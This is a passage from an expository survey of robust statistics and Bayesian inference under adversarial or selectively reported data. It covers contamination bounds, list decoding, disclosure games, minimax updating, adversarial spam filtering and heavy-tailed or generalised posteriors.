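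The data are the same in both cases, but the two possible true values are 2.8 apart, so any estimator is off by at least 1.4 in one of the cases. The median is 50, which is off by exactly 1.4 in each. This bound holds for every estimator, translation-equivariant or not, and more data does not lower it.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) applies the same idea to other quantities. An adversary can make two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 here. If the adversary can also remove honest reports, this limit rises to 2ε. The two true values can then be 5.1 apart, so the unavoidable error rises to 2.5, which is again the median's error.

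Huber's result requires the honest reports to have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. Chen (1998), in *A note on bias robustness of the median*, extended the result to several other ways of measuring corruption, but also proved that the median is not always optimal when the distribution is asymmetric.

### False reports inside the honest range

Removing suspicious reports before taking the mean can fail. A common rule, which deletes anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, deletes nothing in the running example. The ten reports of 350 raise the mean to 80 and the standard deviation to about 90.5, so each is only 2.98 standard deviations from the mean. Moving them further out increases the standard deviation in proportion, and ten identical reports in a hundred can never be more than three standard deviations from the mean. Loh describes this problem as outliers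 "masking" one another.

Measuring distance from the median, and estimating the standard deviation from the median absolute deviation, fixes the masking, so the rule now removes the reports of 350. But an adversary that knows the rule can submit 85 ten times instead. These reports raise the estimated standard deviation slightly, to about 11.4, which puts the cut-off near 86, so the rule keeps them. The mean of the remaining reports is 53.5, which is far better than 80, but its error is still two and a half times the median's.

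Martin and Zamar point out that false reports near the centre, or "inliers", can also do harm by making estimates of spread too small. Ten false reports at 50 lower the estimated standard deviation from 10 to about 8.7, and a removal rule based on that estimate then discards more honest reports.

The adversary in the two-normal argument keeps its reports within the range of honest ones. If the true value is 48.6, all its reports are above 50, but about six in seven are below 70 and only one in a hundred is above 80. The combined data have a standard deviation of 10.6. Someone who knew that honest reports have a standard deviation of 10 could tell from a large enough sample that the data were corrupted, but not whether the false reports were in the upper or lower half.

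*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why this does not make robust estimation hopeless. False data can shift the estimate a lot only if they differ enough from the honest data to be distinguishable. A careful adversary can therefore evade outlier removal, but only by limiting the damage. When a tenth of the reports are corrupted under Huber contamination, the unavoidable part of the damage is 1.4.

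### The price on clean data

The influence function also determines an estimator's precision. For large samples, the variance is the average squared influence of an honest report, divided by n. For the mean, the average squared influence is simply σ², or 100. Every report has an influence of 12.5 on the median in one direction or the other, and 12.5² is about 157. In general, the median's variance is

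1/(4f²n) = (π/2)σ²/n

for normal data, which explains why it is 1.57 times the mean's. The median loses precision because it gives a report of 51 the same pull as a report of 70.

The estimators compare as follows on the running example. The shift is given for ninety honest reports and ten very high ones, and the variance for a hundred honest reports.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Largest influence | Shift | Variance |
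|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, ten off each end | 0.11 | 16.0 | 2.1 | 1.06 |
| Huber's estimator, k = 11.4 | 0.50 | 15.3 | 1.7 | 1.08 |
| Median | 0.50 | 12.5 | 1.4 | 1.57 |

Huber's estimator gives most of the median's protection against false reports with only a small part of its added variance. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, design estimators that balance variance against bias when the false reports may be one-sided. The right balance depends on the number of reports, because variance shrinks with more data and bias does not. When a tenth of the reports are very high, Huber's estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the median in samples of fewer than about fifty reports, and the median has the smaller error in larger samples.

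Accidental errors can produce the median's worst case. Any ten false reports above 51.4 are enough, whether they are 60 or 350, so a typist who keeps adding a zero causes the same shift as an adversary who knows the rule perfectly. Critics say that worst-case guarantees are too pessimistic because accidental errors rarely all push an estimate the same way. This is fair when errors fall evenly on both sides, since the median then has almost no bias and its 57 per cent higher variance guards against something that did not happen.

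A statistician who assumes less about the honest reports must allow for more bias. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) compares the unavoidable bias in estimating a mean under different assumptions when a fraction ε of the reports is corrupted. Leaving out constants, the bias is √ε standard deviations if the honest distribution is only assumed to have finite variance, ε√log(1/ε) if its tails are about as thin as a normal distribution's, and ε if it is exactly normal. With one per cent of reports corrupted, that is 0.1 standard deviations assuming only finite variance and 0.01 assuming a normal distribution.

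### When most reports are false

When more than half the data is corrupted, a single estimate can be arbitrarily wrong, but a short list of estimates may still contain a good one. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable if an efficient method can produce a short list guaranteed to contain an accurate estimate. They write α for the fraction of the data that is honest, which may be far below one half.

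Suppose only 25 of the hundred reports are honest, and they centre on 50. The adversary can arrange the other 75 in three bell-shaped clusters around 150, 250 and 350. Nothing in the data identifies the cluster at 50 as the honest one, but a list of all four centres includes the true value.

The adversary can create only a limited number of convincing clusters, because each one uses up reports. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) outline a counting argument based on this in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*. A simple case is a single quantity with a large sample. A value is a candidate if a quarter of the reports could be an honest sample centred on it. We list candidates one at a time, each at least 40 points from those already listed, until no more qualify. About 95 per cent of an honest sample falls within 20 points of its centre, so each listed candidate needs nearly 24 per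 cent of all the reports within 20 points of it. These ranges do not overlap, so the list has at most four entries. The true value is also a candidate, so it must be within 40 points of one on the list.

A longer list can be more accurate. The same count allows ten candidates if they need to be only 10 points apart, and fifty if they need to be only 2 points apart. Chen and colleagues studied this trade-off for reports that each contain many measurements. To get within r standard deviations of the truth, the list doesn't need to grow with the number of measurements per report, but the logarithm of its length may have to grow in proportion to (log(1/α)/r)². Halving r therefore raises the length of the list to roughly its fourth power.

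Random sampling gives a cruder list. Eleven of the hundred reports drawn at random have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.75¹¹) of including at least one honest report, which is typically within about 10 points of the truth.

Choosing from the list requires information from outside the data. Charikar and colleagues suggest using a small set of verified reports, and show that the number needed to choose among m candidates grows roughly as log m. When the clusters are 100 points apart, one verified report is nearly always enough. When there are fifty candidates 2 points apart, the list is of little use, because averaging 25 verified reports gives a standard error of 2 without it. The untrusted data are more valuable when each report contains many measurements. A statistician using verified reports alone would need more of them as the number of measurements grew, but choosing from the list removes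 that need.

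## Bayesian updating when the source wants to mislead

A Bayesian, unlike someone who takes the median, has to model the source of each report. This is necessary even when every report is true, because a source can mislead by choosing which facts to pass on.

Yudkowsky (2007), in the essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to mention:

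- If the speaker settled on those three tosses before seeing any of them, each head doubles the odds. They become 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.
- If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the probability is only 0.59. A coin that favours tails produces three or more heads in ten tosses 70 per cent of the time.
- If the speaker names every head, the other seven tosses were tails. The odds are 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06.

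Yudkowsky's rule is therefore to condition on the fact that this speaker, with this way of choosing, said these words.

The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. Suppose the host must open an empty door that the contestant did not pick. If the prize is behind door 3, he has to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he can open either door 2 or door 3, and he opens door 2 with probability q. The posterior probability of door 1 is then q/(1 + q), which is one third if he chooses between the two at random. People who condition only on door 2 being empty get one half.

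*Updating Probabilities* (2014) discusses when conditioning on a message's content alone gives the right answer. The condition, called "coarsening at random", is that a message is equally likely in every state of the world compatible with it. The host in the Monty Hall problem cannot satisfy this condition, because when the contestant has picked door 1 and the prize is behind it, the host would have to be certain to open door 2 and also certain to open door 3.

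### Stopping rules and the likelihood principle

Yudkowsky's rule seems to conflict with the likelihood principle, which most Bayesians accept. Under this principle, the evidence from an experiment depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, so the experimenter's private reason for stopping when she did makes no difference. But if a speaker's motives matter when he chooses which tosses to mention, an experimenter's motives would seem to matter too when she chooses how many tosses to make.

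Suppose an experimenter wants people to believe that the coin favours heads. She tosses it until heads or tails leads by four, and reports every toss. A heads lead of four gives odds of 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Her motive does not weaken this evidence, because a coin that favours heads reaches a heads lead of four before a tails lead of four with probability 16/17, and a coin that favours tails does so with probability 1/17, which again gives a ratio of 16.

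Now suppose she keeps starting new runs until heads win one, and reports only that run. She will get such a run eventually with either coin, and the tosses within it have the same distribution for both coins. Her report is therefore no evidence about which coin she has.

In the first case, the probability of what she reports under a hypothesis h is

P(data | h) × P(she stops here | data)

The second factor is the same for every h, so it cancels when the Bayesian compares hypotheses. In the second case, many different histories could lie behind the same report, and the Bayesian has to add them up:

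P(report | h) = sum over all possible data of P(data | h) × P(report | data)

When a source wants to mislead, the probability that she would choose a particular report given the data generally does not cancel out of Bayes' rule. This is consistent with the likelihood principle, which still applies, but to the likelihood of the report. A stopping rule is irrelevant if the experimenter reports all her data and decides when to stop using only that data. If she already knew a coin's bias and let it influence when she stopped flipping, the rule would matter.

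### Seventy heads in a hundred tosses

Suppose someone tosses the same coin 2,000 times and shows us 100 of the tosses, 70 heads and 30 tails. If we take this sample at face value, the odds that the coin favours heads are 2⁴⁰ to 1, or about 1.1 trillion to 1, because heads outnumber tails by 40.

If the sender could pick any 100 tosses, the report is almost no evidence about which side the coin favours. A coin that favours tails still gives about 667 heads in 2,000 tosses, and the sender needs only 70 of them. The sender could have shown 100 heads, but 70 is more convincing because an honest sample from a coin that favours heads would contain about 67. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that a strategy like this is close to the best a sender can do when the receiver cannot check what was left out. The sender claims a more favourable state than the true one and shows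 a large dataset that looks as it would if the claim were true.

If the 100 tosses had to be consecutive, the sender had only 1,901 runs to choose from. If the coin favours tails, the probability that a given run contains exactly 70 heads is about 6 in 100 trillion, and the probability that at least one of the 1,901 runs does is at most 1.2 in ten billion. If the coin favours heads, there is almost always at least one such run. The existence of the run therefore gives odds of at least 8.5 billion to 1 in favour of the heads coin, even if the sender searched for it.

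*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) gives the matching result for significance tests. If a useless new method has a chance α of passing a test, a reporter who picks the best of N independent results can report a pass with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. With α = 0.05 and N = 20, this probability is 64 per cent. When α is very small, the probability is close to Nα, so a choice among N results weakens the evidence by a factor of about N.

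This suggests a general conjecture that a receiver can trust even an adversary's data after subtracting the description length, the number of bits needed to specify which data the sender chose. Picking one run of 100 consecutive tosses out of 1,901 takes about 11 bits. The 70 heads are worth 40 bits at face value, leaving 29 bits, or odds of about 580 million to 1. Picking any 100 tosses out of 2,000 takes about 568 bits, far more than the 40 available, so the conjecture guarantees nothing in that case.

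The conjecture is right only under a further condition. For a report that shows a particular selection of tosses, the exact odds are

face-value odds × (s₁/s₀)

where s₁ is the probability that the sender would show this selection, given what it contains, if the coin favours heads, and s₀ is the same probability if the coin favours tails. Since s₀ cannot exceed 1, the odds are at least the face-value odds times s₁. If a sender with a heads-favouring coin would choose one of the 1,901 runs at random, s₁ is 1/1,901 and the discount of 11 bits is enough. But s₁ could be much smaller. A perverse sender might show runs with many heads only when the coin favours tails. Then s₁ is zero, and the report proves the opposite of what it appears to show.

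| How the sender chooses | Odds that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Fixes the 100 tosses before seeing them | 1.1 trillion to 1 |
| Looks for a run with 70 heads, whichever coin it is | at least 8.5 billion to 1 |
| Picks a run at random if the coin favours heads, searches for one if it favours tails | at least 580 million to 1 |
| Picks any 70 heads and 30 tails | about 1 to 1 |
| Shows many heads only if the coin favours tails | 0 |

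### When silence counts against the sender

Yudkowsky's main example is a clever arguer who is paid to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He may say only true things but can leave out anything. Suppose there are ten possible signs of a diamond, such as a blue stamp on the box. Each is present with probability two thirds if the box has a diamond and one third if it is empty, and the arguer lists every sign that is present.

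Starting from 0.5, the probability of a diamond rises to 0.59 when the arguer names a third sign and to 0.69 when he names a fourth. If he then stops, it falls to 0.20, because his silence shows that the other six signs are absent. Yudkowsky describes this slow rise and sharp drop in a comment under the essay. Another commenter points out that silence is informative only if the arguer chose it. If lightning struck him just after the fourth sign, the probability would stay at 0.69.

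Economists study such situations as disclosure games, in which a sender can hide evidence but can't forge it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed the basic case in 1981. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller can prove it or say nothing. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was of average quality, 50, every seller with a better product would prove its quality. The remaining products would average 25, so sellers with products above 25 would offer proof too. This repeats until every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose, and buyers take silence as proof of the lowest quality.

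Silence is weaker evidence of low quality when the seller may have no proof to offer. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that a seller with proof then discloses it only if quality is above some threshold, and that buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has proof. If three sellers in four have proof of their quality, the threshold in the example is 33⅓. Half of the silent sellers have no proof and average 50, while the other half have proof but hide it, and average 16⅔, so the overall average is 33⅓. A seller who can prove a quality of exactly 33⅓ is therefore indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. As the share of sellers with proof rises, the average quality of silent sellers falls.

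A buyer who ignores all this would value a silent seller's product at 50. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that a receiver of this kind, who weighs the displayed evidence carefully but ignores how advocates selected it, is still a Bayesian, but one who wrongly assumes that the choice of what to disclose is unrelated to the truth.

Suspicion can do harm too, including to senders with something good to offer. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a proposer who knows several workable policies and offers one to a responder. In the paper's example, each policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, where x is random and averages 1. Rejection is worth 0 to both. About 86 per cent of policies benefit both sides, so the responder would approve one picked at random.

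A responder who cannot evaluate the proposal must assume the proposer picked his own favourite. The average value of x for his favourite of K policies is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 1.83 for three policies and 2.08 for four. Approval therefore makes sense when the proposer has three policies to choose from, but not when he has four.

With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate the proposal, the proposer fears being caught, so he offers a policy that benefits both sides 84 per cent of the time. The responder still accepts only 34 per cent of proposals. The proposer's average payoff is 0.58, but it would be 0.90 if he let chance pick the policy. Similarly, the sender with the coin could make the full 2⁴⁰ odds credible by letting the receiver choose which 100 tosses to see.

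### Playing against the worst possible source

Disclosure games assume that the sender's aim is known. A more cautious receiver can assume that the sender wants the receiver's answer to be as wrong as possible. One side's gain is then the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. The receiver looks for the minimax rule, the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

Suppose again that the valve has a 0.3 probability of being open and that the inspector is right four times in five. One report in five now comes from an adversary who knows the valve's true state. The receiver states a probability that the valve is open, and the loss is the squared difference between this number and the truth, which is 1 for open and 0 for closed.

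If the adversary always lies, a report of "open" has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when the valve is open and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36 when it is closed. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior probability that the valve is open of 0.43 after "open" and 0.19 after "closed". If the receiver states these probabilities, the adversary has no better strategy than always lying, and the receiver can't improve on them against that strategy. Stating them is therefore the minimax rule. It is also the ordinary Bayesian answer for a receiver who is certain that the adversary always lies. Statisticians call this belief a least favourable prior because it makes the Bayesian's task hardest.

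| What the receiver states | Average loss, all reports honest | Average loss, one report in five a deliberate lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 always, ignoring the report | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.63 or 0.10, taking the report at face value | 0.143 | 0.219 |
| 0.43 or 0.19, the minimax rule | 0.164 | 0.196 |

Taking the reports at face value is worse than ignoring them if a fifth of them are lies. The minimax rule keeps the loss to at most 0.196 whatever the adversary does, but it is somewhat less accurate if everyone is honest. Once the adversary sends three eighths of the reports, it can make a report of "open" equally likely in both states, and the receiver can do no better than to state 0.30 every time. The adversary in the two-normal argument uses the same tactic.

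*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) treats Monty Hall and similar problems as a game between a quizmaster, who chooses the message, and a contestant. The contestant's worst-case guarantee also holds if nobody is hostile and the contestant doesn't know how the quizmaster chooses. For a contestant trying to win the prize, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) notes that the minimax strategy is always to switch doors. If the quizmaster must open an empty door, switching wins two times in three, however he chooses between doors.

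Finding a minimax rule gets harder as the adversary's options multiply. In the talk *Robust Probabilistic Inference*, Mansour describes joint work with Aviad Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz on a game in which an adversary picks a rule for altering the observations and a predictor tries to infer the state of the world. Their algorithm uses any existing program for ordinary Bayesian inference to compute a nearly optimal strategy. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of observations and the number of rules the adversary might use, but the number of rules can be enormous. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose which ten of a hundred yes-or-no reports to flip.

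### Experts, some of them hostile

The minimax answer to one common problem is simple enough to write down. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) considers a group of experts who each report "high" or "low" about a question with two possible answers, such as whether it will rain. The truthful experts are equally accurate, but nobody knows how far their errors coincide. A known number k of the experts are adversaries, who know the answer and everyone else's report and can coordinate. Guo and Kong measure an aggregation rule by its regret, which is its expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the truthful reports and knows how they are related.

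The trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest reports has the smallest worst-case regret when the loss is the plain distance between forecast and truth. If two of ten experts are adversaries and seven of the ten report "high", dropping two reports at each end leaves six, five of them "high", so the forecast is 5/6.

The worst-case regret is

e(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ)

where e is a truthful expert's error rate and γ is the adversaries' share of the experts. If truthful experts are wrong a fifth of the time, the regret is 0.20 with almost no adversaries, 0.225 when they are a tenth of the group and 0.27 when they are a fifth. Adding more experts does not reduce it, because the truthful ones may all be wrong together. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and equally easy to get wrong, the regret reaches 0.5 when γ is three eighths, as it would for someone who ignored the experts. Beyond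 that point, the best rule does ignore them.

Forecasts should be more cautious under squared loss. With the same experts and a fifth of them hostile, Guo and Kong's best rule stays between 0.27 and 0.73, even if all the experts agree. It also requires the receiver to know how accurate the truthful experts are. Without that knowledge, the minimax forecast is the prior, or one half if the prior is also unknown.

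Guo and Kong tested their rules on 100 image classifiers that decided whether a picture belonged to a given class, such as cats. They added up to 40 adversaries that always contradicted the majority. Their rule for squared loss had the smallest regret, although a majority vote came close because the honest classifiers were accurate. Plain averaging did badly as the number of adversaries grew. When a few adversaries answered at random instead, averaging beat the minimax rule, which was designed for a more harmful attack.

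The guarantees depend on truthful experts being equally accurate. Suppose 98 experts know nothing and report a probability of 50 per cent, one knows the answer and reports 100 per cent, and one adversary reports 0 per cent. The reports would look the same if the expert reporting 0 per cent knew the answer and the one reporting 100 per cent were the adversary. Guo and Kong prove that when experts can differ this much, a single adversary is enough to make 50 per cent the best forecast, however many truthful experts there are.

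### Putting probabilities on the adversary's aims

Real adversaries usually want something more specific than to maximize the receiver's error. A spammer wants an email to reach its readers, and every change to the message has some drawback for the spammer. Standard game theory can take these aims and drawbacks into account, but it assumes that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that this is unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to hide them. Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, treats the problem from the point of view of the defender, who assigns probabilities to whatever she does not know about the adversary.

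Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, applied this to a spam filter. An ordinary Bayesian filter learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The spammer, however, may have turned an original message x into the message x′ that the filter receives, so the filter needs

P(x′ | spam) = sum over x of P(spammer turns x into x′) × P(x | spam)

To estimate the first factor, the defender simulates many possible spammers. For each one, she draws at random how much he gains if the message gets through, how much he loses by making a change, how willing he is to take risks, and how likely he thinks the filter is to catch each version. She then works out which change would be best for him. Her probability for a given change is the share of simulated spammers who choose it.

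When spammers choose words to mislead a filter, a word that once suggested an email was legitimate can become evidence that it is spam. Suppose "meeting" appears in 30 per cent of legitimate emails and 2 per cent of unaltered spam. An ordinary filter treats the word as 15 to 1 evidence that an email is legitimate. If nine in ten spammers whose messages lack the word now add it, it appears in 90 per cent of spam and becomes 3 to 1 evidence that an email is spam. An email without the word is then much more likely to be legitimate than before.

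Naveiro and colleagues used a collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam, and simulated a spammer who could add one word to each message. The attack reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes, an ordinary filter, from 88.6 to 76.1 per cent and raised the share of spam it missed from 19 to 50 per cent. The filter that modelled the spammer was 91.9 per cent accurate on the attacked emails and missed 17.7 per cent of the spam. When the spammer could add two words, a faster version of the new filter was 90.4 per cent accurate, compared with 72.4 per cent for naive Bayes. On two other collections, naive Bayes missed all of the spam under the two-word attack.

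The new filter did better on attacked emails than naive Bayes on clean ones. Naveiro and colleagues explain that a spammer would rarely leave a message unaltered, so the filter can clear legitimate emails that look like spam but show no sign of tampering. The same inference would let spam through if spammers stopped altering their messages. The main test also favoured the new filter, because the simulated spammer's gains and costs matched the averages built into the filter.

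A spammer's best move depends on what he expects the filter to do, which depends on what he thinks the defender believes about him, and so on without end. Rios Insua and colleagues recommend modeling these beliefs only as far as the defender has information, then assigning a deliberately vague probability distribution to the next level of beliefs.

### The objection that the model may be wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the answer is only as good as the model of the adversary. The report of 70 heads justified odds of anything from zero to a trillion to 1, depending on the sender. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem. If nothing is known about how the host chooses between two empty doors, the probability that the prize is behind the contestant's door could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Switching is therefore never worse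 than staying, but it may be no better. If the host may also decline to open a door, he might open one only when the contestant has picked the prize, in which case switching always loses.

Anyone who interprets a report relies on some model of its source. Taking the report at face value assumes that the sender's choices had nothing to do with the truth, which is often the least plausible model. Rejecting everything from an interested party is no safer. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" can become an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side has no reason to suppose that an opponent is hiding more of them, so the opponent's facts should still count.

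A Bayesian who is unsure about the source can also include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the sender fixed the 100 tosses in advance, and a 1 per cent chance that the sender would have picked out 70 heads and 30 tails to report whichever coin it was. An honest sample from a coin that favours heads contains exactly 70 heads about 6.7 per cent of the time, so the report has a probability of about 0.077 if the coin favours heads and 0.01 if it favours tails. The odds that the coin favours heads are then 7.7 to 1, compared with 1.1 trillion to 1 if the sender is certainly honest. Even a one-in-a-million chance of cherry-picking would reduce the odds to about 67,000 to 1. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the sender, so checking how the sender chose the tosses is more useful than seeing more tosses from the same sender.

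An approximate model of the attacker can still be useful. Naveiro and colleagues tested their filter against spammers whose beliefs about the filter differed from those built into it. Its accuracy stayed above 87 per cent, and it was more robust than a game-theoretic filter designed as if those beliefs were known exactly. But the spammers attacked only by adding a word, so the test does not cover kinds of attack the defender hadn't thought of. A receiver who can't list the possible attacks can use methods that need only a limit on the number of false reports, such as the median, or alter the posterior to limit the influence of outliers.

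## Making Bayesian posteriors resistant to bad data

An ordinary posterior is the prior multiplied by one likelihood factor for each report. A single extreme factor can outweigh all the rest. A Bayesian who has no model of the adversary can reduce this risk by limiting how much each report counts.

Suppose five reports are 46, 49, 50, 55 and 350. A Bayesian assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 10 and starts from a flat prior, which treats all values alike. The posterior is then normal, centred on the reports' mean of 110, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The standard deviation would be the same if the last report were 51, so the posterior gives no sign that anything is wrong.

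### Heavy-tailed likelihoods

The centre is at 110 because a normal density falls extremely fast away from its mean. The four ordinary reports favour a true value of 50 over one of 110 by a factor of about e⁷², but the report of 350 favours 110 over 50 by a factor of e¹⁶².

A Student-t distribution looks much like a normal one near its centre, but in the tails its density falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. With four degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails) and a scale of 10, the report of 350 is only 3 times as likely under 110 as under 50. The other four reports together are several billion times as likely under 50 as under 110. The table shows how the two posteriors change as the fifth report moves away from the others.

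| Fifth report | Centre with normal errors | Most probable value with Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 51.9 |
| 70 | 54 | 52.7 |
| 100 | 60 | 51.9 |
| 350 | 110 | 50.3 |
| 3.5 million | 700,040 | 50.0 |

Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 studied which distribution tails make a posterior disregard a source of information as its conflict with the rest grows. O'Hagan and Pericchi review later proofs of this behavior in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. The proofs cover models with many location parameters, but not the complicated models that Bayesians routinely use.

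The Student-t distribution works less well when the Bayesian must also estimate the scale of the errors, σ. An outlier at a very large distance z contributes a factor proportional to σ^ν/z^(ν+1), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. The power of z cancels because it is the same for every hypothesis, but σ^ν favours larger values of σ. *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (2016) calls this partial robustness, because the outlier's effect is limited but does not disappear.

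*Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (Desgagné, 2015) removes the remaining effect by using even heavier tails, which fall roughly like 1/|z| divided by a power of log|z|, so that σ also cancels in the limit. The result also requires the ordinary reports to outnumber the outliers on each side separately. Forty ordinary reports could withstand 39 outliers far above them and another 39 far below. An adversary would put all its reports on one side, where it needs only 40 to violate this condition.

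All these results concern outliers that move infinitely far away, but an adversary can keep its reports closer. Under the Student-t likelihood in the example, a report has the most influence when it is 20 points from the estimate. If ten of a hundred reports are false, placing them at 350 shifts the most probable value by about 0.2, but placing them at 72 shifts it by about 1.8. The same number of false reports can shift the median by at most 1.4. *Reconciliating Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) describes some influence in this "grey zone" as desirable, since a moderately distant report may well be genuine. An adversary can exploit that uncertainty by placing false reports there.

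A large group of false reports that agree with one another does more damage. In *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026) took 1,000 observations with a noise level of 1, raised about 40 per cent of the responses by 6, and fitted straight-line models. On clean test data, the typical prediction error was 2.60 with a normal likelihood and 2.32 with a Student-t likelihood, compared with 1 for a perfect fit. Those errors correspond to fitted lines about 2.4 and 2.1 too high. The Student-t line would have been less than 1 too high if the model had used the true noise level, so the extra error probably arose because the estimated scale grew until it covered both the raised and the unaltered responses.

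### Generalised posteriors

A Student-t likelihood is still a claim about how errors arise. A generalised posterior drops that claim and replaces the negative log-likelihood with any loss function ρ:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−Σ ρ(xᵢ − θ))

Squared loss, suitably scaled, recovers the normal model. Marusic and colleagues call these distributions M-posteriors, after the M-estimators that minimise the same sum. They prove that with enough data, an M-posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the corresponding M-estimate.

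The posterior breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted reports that can move the whole posterior arbitrarily far. Distance here means the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The posterior breaks down when its mean or variance can grow without limit.

| Loss | Prior | Posterior breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Squared (normal model) | Normal | 1/n |
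| Convex with limited pull, such as Huber's | Flat | 1/2 |
| Convex with limited pull | Exponential-like tails | At least 1/2, approaching 1/2 as n grows |
| Convex with limited pull | Normal, or other tails lighter than exponential | None: the posterior cannot break |
| Unlimited, but with pull that falls to zero | Flat | 1/2 |
| Bounded, such as Tukey's | Any with finite mean and variance | None: the posterior cannot break |

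In the first row, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the reports, so a single report can move it any distance, even with a normal prior. In the second row, each report's pull has a fixed maximum, so breaking the posterior takes as many false reports as honest ones. A prior with exponential-like tails also has a limited pull. If the loss is |x − θ| and the prior is proportional to exp(−|θ − 50|), the prior acts exactly like an extra report with the value 50 that nobody can corrupt. Breaking the posterior from a hundred reports then takes 51 false ones instead of 50.

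A normal prior pulls harder the further the estimate moves from the prior's centre, while the combined pull of the reports has a maximum. The two must therefore balance somewhere, even if every report is false. This means the posterior technically never breaks down, but the balance point may be so far away that the answer is unusable. If the prior has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and Huber's loss has a cut-off of 11.4 points, a hundred false reports can move the most probable value by 1,140 points, and 10,000 can move it by 114,000.

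Marusic and colleagues call this effect of light-tailed priors "strange", but they call bounded losses "undesirable", since these prevent the posterior from showing that something has gone catastrophically wrong. Tukey's loss, for example, stops growing at a fixed distance, usually 4.685 standard deviations, where it equals about 3.7. Suppose all hundred reports are 350 and the prior is again normal around 50. The reports can favour 350 by a factor of at most about e³⁶⁶, while the prior favours 50 by a factor of e⁴⁵⁰. The posterior therefore stays near 50, as it would with no reports at all. If the prior was wrong and the reports were right, the posterior would give no sign of it. Marusic and colleagues therefore recommend losses that keep growing, however slowly.

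A high breakdown point also doesn't make the posterior's stated uncertainty reliable. With 10,000 reports, a tenth of them false and very high, the posterior based on Huber's loss has a standard deviation of about 0.12 and is centred on 51.7, fourteen standard deviations above the true value of 50.

Limiting each report's pull can cause bias even when all the data are honest. In one example, Marusic and colleagues apply Huber's method to waiting times that follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on only one side. The long waits are genuine, but the method reduces their pull, so the posterior settles on too high a rate of events. Subtracting the average pull that honest data would exert corrects this, but it requires knowing the shape of the honest distribution.

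### Bounding comparisons between hypotheses

The likelihood can be fragile to bad data even when all observations lie in a narrow range. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (Khribch and Alquier, 2026) gives an example where, under the model, observations are spread evenly between 0 and θ. Nearly all the actual observations are between 0 and 0.1, but on average two in each sample fall between 0.1 and 0.9. An observation of 0.8 is impossible if θ is below 0.8, so a single one reduces the posterior probability that θ is 0.1 to zero, however many other observations are consistent with that value.

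Rho-posteriors, which Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé introduced in 2020, compare hypotheses in pairs and limit what each observation can add to the comparison. If an observation is r times as probable under a rival hypothesis as under θ, it counts for

ψ(r) = (√r − 1)/(√r + 1)

instead of log r. Near r = 1, four times ψ is almost the same as the logarithm. At r = 4 the values are 1.33 and 1.39. At r = 1 trillion the logarithm is 27.6, but four times ψ is just under 4, which is its maximum. In the example with 0.8, the impossible observation counts heavily against 0.1 but can't rule it out.

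The original method scores each θ by comparing it with its strongest rival. Finding that rival for every θ makes the posterior impractical to compute. Khribch and Alquier replace the strongest rival with a weighted average that gives strong rivals most of the weight, and then approximate the resulting posterior with simpler distributions.

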